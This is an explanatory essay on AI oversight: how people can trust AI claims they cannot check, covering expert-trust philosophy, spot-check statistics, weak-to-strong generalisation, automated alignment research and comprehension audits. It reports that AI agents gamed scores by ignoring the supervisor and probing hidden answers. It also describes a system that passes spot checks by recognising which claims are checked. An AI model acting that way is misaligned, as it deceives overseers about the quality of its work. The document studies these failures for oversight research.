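Testing a critic on known errors is one example of a more general method, in which the overseer checks the claims that can be checked and uses the results to decide how far to trust a system on the others. People already judge human experts this way. Few patients can follow a surgeon's reasoning, but they can ask how earlier operations turned out.

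### Relying on someone who knows more

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can rationally believe something without having any evidence for it themselves, if they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took about 50 more, and one of the five groups that analysed the data spent another 60. No author could have done all this alone, and many wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

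Hardwig adds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. For the physics paper, different people have the evidence for different parts. If an AI system produces a claim and no person has checked it, every human in the chain is a layperson. Hardwig says laypeople can reject an expert's view when the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He notes that these grounds matter less among fellow experts, who can test the argument itself, but they matter a great deal to an overseer when nobody can test the AI's argument.

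Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to Hardwig's calling this trust "blind" and listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts. The last column of the table applies them to AI.

| Evidence | With human experts | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other can't | Useful if the critic is good at finding errors |
| Agreement | Other experts reach the same view | Weak if the others are similar models |
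| Credentials | Degrees and colleagues' opinions | Test scores, which may not carry over to new work or a new version |
| Interests | Who pays the expert | The developer's interests, and whatever training rewarded |
| Track record | Earlier answers turned out to be right | Strong, for claims similar to the earlier ones |

According to Goldman, a smooth, quick reply is weak evidence of human expertise because good debaters can learn to sound well informed. It is even weaker evidence from a language model, which can write fluently about almost anything. Bias is also harder to spot in a model. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader can look up who funded a report, but if training has rewarded a model for producing answers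 that raters like, the bias may be invisible in any single answer, and a rival model trained the same way may share it.

Agreement between models is the easiest of the five to overrate. Suppose a model accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which raises a claim from 50% to 80%. When a second model also accepts the claim, the overseer should multiply the odds again by

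P(second accepts | first accepts, claim true) / P(second accepts | first accepts, claim false)

If the second model has the same accuracy and makes unrelated mistakes, its agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the probability rises from 80% to 94%. If it instead accepts 95% of the claims the first model correctly accepted and 90% of those the first model mistakenly accepted, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and the probability rises to 81%. Goldman makes the same point about a guru's followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's word no matter how many of them there are.

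Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add support. The second expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or can examine the first expert's reasons and look for objections the first missed. Running a proof through an independently written kernel is an example of a separate route. Asking another copy of the same model whether it agrees provides neither kind of support, unless the copy can find mistakes the original overlooked.

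Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something others don't. Track records are hard to get for human experts, and a juror can't test the witnesses. An overseer can put thousands of questions to an AI system in an afternoon, so track records are stronger evidence about AI than about people, provided the test questions resemble the ones that matter. As with forecasters, a good record on one kind of question may not extend to another.

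### What 300 clean checks show

Suppose an overseer picks *n* of a system's claims at random, checks them properly and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean checks, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, so a system that makes a million claims could be wrong about 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks. If the checker notices only half the errors, these bounds double.

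The calculation applies only to the claims from which the overseer drew the sample. Say a system makes 10,000 claims, and people can check 9,000 of them. If the overseer checks a sample of 300 and finds no errors, they can be fairly confident that no more than about 90 of the 9,000 are wrong. All of the other 1,000 could be wrong without affecting the result. This is a realistic worry, because uncheckable claims tend to be different in kind from checkable ones. In the Kosmos reports, for example, the syntheses were right much less often than the data analyses.

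Spot checks also fail if the system can identify which claims someone will check. It could then be wrong on 20% of the unchecked claims and still pass every check.

| Share of checks the system recognises | Chance of 300 clean checks |
|---|---|
| 0% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% |

The overseer can collect all the system's answers before drawing the sample to check, so that the system can't tell from the questions which answers will be chosen. But a capable system may still recognise kinds of claim that nobody can check, such as a forecast for 2100, however the sample is drawn.

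### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Researchers can study the step from checked to unchecked claims by taking questions with known answers and withholding most of the answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI, using a weak model in place of the human overseer. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision.

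If the strong model learned only to copy its supervisor, it would do no better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped that it already had the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so that even faulty labels could show it which task to perform. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

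If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and a worse one has a negative PGR.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest student with the smallest supervisor had a median PGR of about 0.25. This rose to nearly 0.8 when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. PGR was close to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors, and usually about 0.1 when students predicted which chatbot answers people would prefer. The chatbot result is the most worrying for oversight because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

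When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches the compatible theoretical conclusion that a good result depends on an accurate, well-calibrated supervisor and on not training the student for too long.

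These experiments are three years old, and Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they differ from the real problem. The strong models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. A model whose knowledge goes beyond anything people have written down would not have that help. Its training on so much human writing might also make human mistakes easier to imitate than a smaller model's mistakes were in these experiments. Nobody can calculate a PGR for questions that people can't answer, because the formula requires a score against correct answers.

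### Automating the search for a better method

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem in parallel. The copies proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The supervisor and student were both small open models, and the task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

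The agents had advantages besides skill. They put in 800 hours, more than two people could work in a week. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever did well on the test. Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the best method's PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still double the human figure. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't implement the idea well enough. They may be right, but they tested only one idea.

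The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the code to check whether it worked. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified these entries. But Wen and colleagues report that some of the mathematics and coding shortcuts also worked on harder or unfamiliar test questions, which are meant to expose such shortcuts.

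A person who understands a method can see that it ignores the supervisor, even when its score is excellent. Wen and colleagues could still spot this. They write that the agents' ideas remain understandable "for now" and take far less time to check than to invent. They expect that if developers reward only results, agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow. Anthropic calls research that people can no longer interpret "alien science". An overseer would have to judge such research by its scores alone, and scores have already failed to expose some of the agents' shortcuts.

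If a method does work across many subjects, Anthropic hopes to use it to train AI researchers to judge vaguer work, such as whether a research project is worth doing. This would extend trust from a task with an answer key to tasks without one. The drop from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on coding is a reason for caution, because the method lost half its benefit even though both tasks had an answer key.

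### Findings that only a few people know

A better test uses questions whose answers are known to someone but unpublished. A model can't find the answer by searching or remember it from training, but someone who knows it can grade the model's response. The test of Google's Co-Scientist on José Penadés's unpublished work had this design, although earlier papers contained much of the answer.

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten mathematical questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They had the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the problems for a week, and nobody graded the attempts. In the stricter second round, the organisers tested four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that university teams had built on publicly available models (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Experts refereed the solutions for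 correctness and clarity (*Mathematics in the age of AI*, 2026).

Tests like this come closer to the overseer's real situation than almost any other, because the system must produce something not yet published. But they are small. By the same calculation as for spot checks, ten correct proofs out of ten would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. Each question can be used only once, because after the answer is published, search engines can find it and future training data can include it. The questions are also limited to ones that someone has already solved, so even a perfect score doesn't show how a system performs on problems that no one has been able to solve.

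*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) applies the idea to whole research projects. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on each. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The original authors graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers.

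This is the most direct evidence here on whether success on checkable claims carries over to the rest. Tests can check the agents' engineering, but an overseer who trusted their conclusions because their code worked would have been wrong in both projects. Two projects is a very small sample, though, and the graders knew they were marking rivals to their own papers, so they might have been too hard on an approach they hadn't thought of. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the team will repeat the tests regularly, which matters because the agents may improve quickly.

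### Requiring people to understand the work

Another approach is to limit how far AI-assisted work can outpace the understanding of the people responsible for it. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposed that AI companies let independent auditors question their researchers about work that AI systems helped produce. The auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and call in the researchers responsible at short notice. The researchers would have to explain the work in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without using AI to answer.

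Between them, they would need to thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and when it fails, and why they made the main decisions. They would need to be familiar with the findings and how the team analysed them. Nobody would have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since no one in the field can do that reliably. If the team failed, the company would have to pause the work and any release that depended on it until the team had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything.

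The audits spot-check people, and the same arithmetic applies. If a tenth of a company's projects would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of catching at least one. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance.

The case for audits rests partly on signs that people are reading less of what AI writes. In a study of open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits* found that regular contributors' median code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest. The drop may partly reflect cleaner code, and leading companies' private work could look different. But *Comprehension Audits* argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

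Scalable oversight is supposed to help people judge AI claims they can't check directly. Some laboratories may already use it privately, but the proposal reports finding no documented case in production, so outsiders can't judge how well it works beyond experiments.

Audits could slow useful work, mainly because researchers would need time to understand their projects well enough to pass. The meetings themselves would take comparatively little time. The proposal estimates that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, excluding the auditors' training and access to systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI logs 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. If a person needed two and a half hours to understand each day of agent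 work, keeping up would fill almost the entire working day. A company that accepted this alone could fall behind its competitors, which is why the proposal's long-term goal is for governments to require audits.

People also don't always need to understand a result to trust it. Levent Alpöge had not mastered much of the mathematics in his Riemann proof when he released it, and might well have failed an audit of this kind. But Lean had checked every step, so delaying the result would have made little sense. The argument for audits is much stronger where no such check exists, as with a new training method whose only support is a good score. Even there, a pass would show only that people understand what they did. The grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures, so a team could explain a mistaken conclusion perfectly and pass. Nobody has tried the audits yet, so we don't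 know whether people who pass them are better at noticing when an AI system is wrong.
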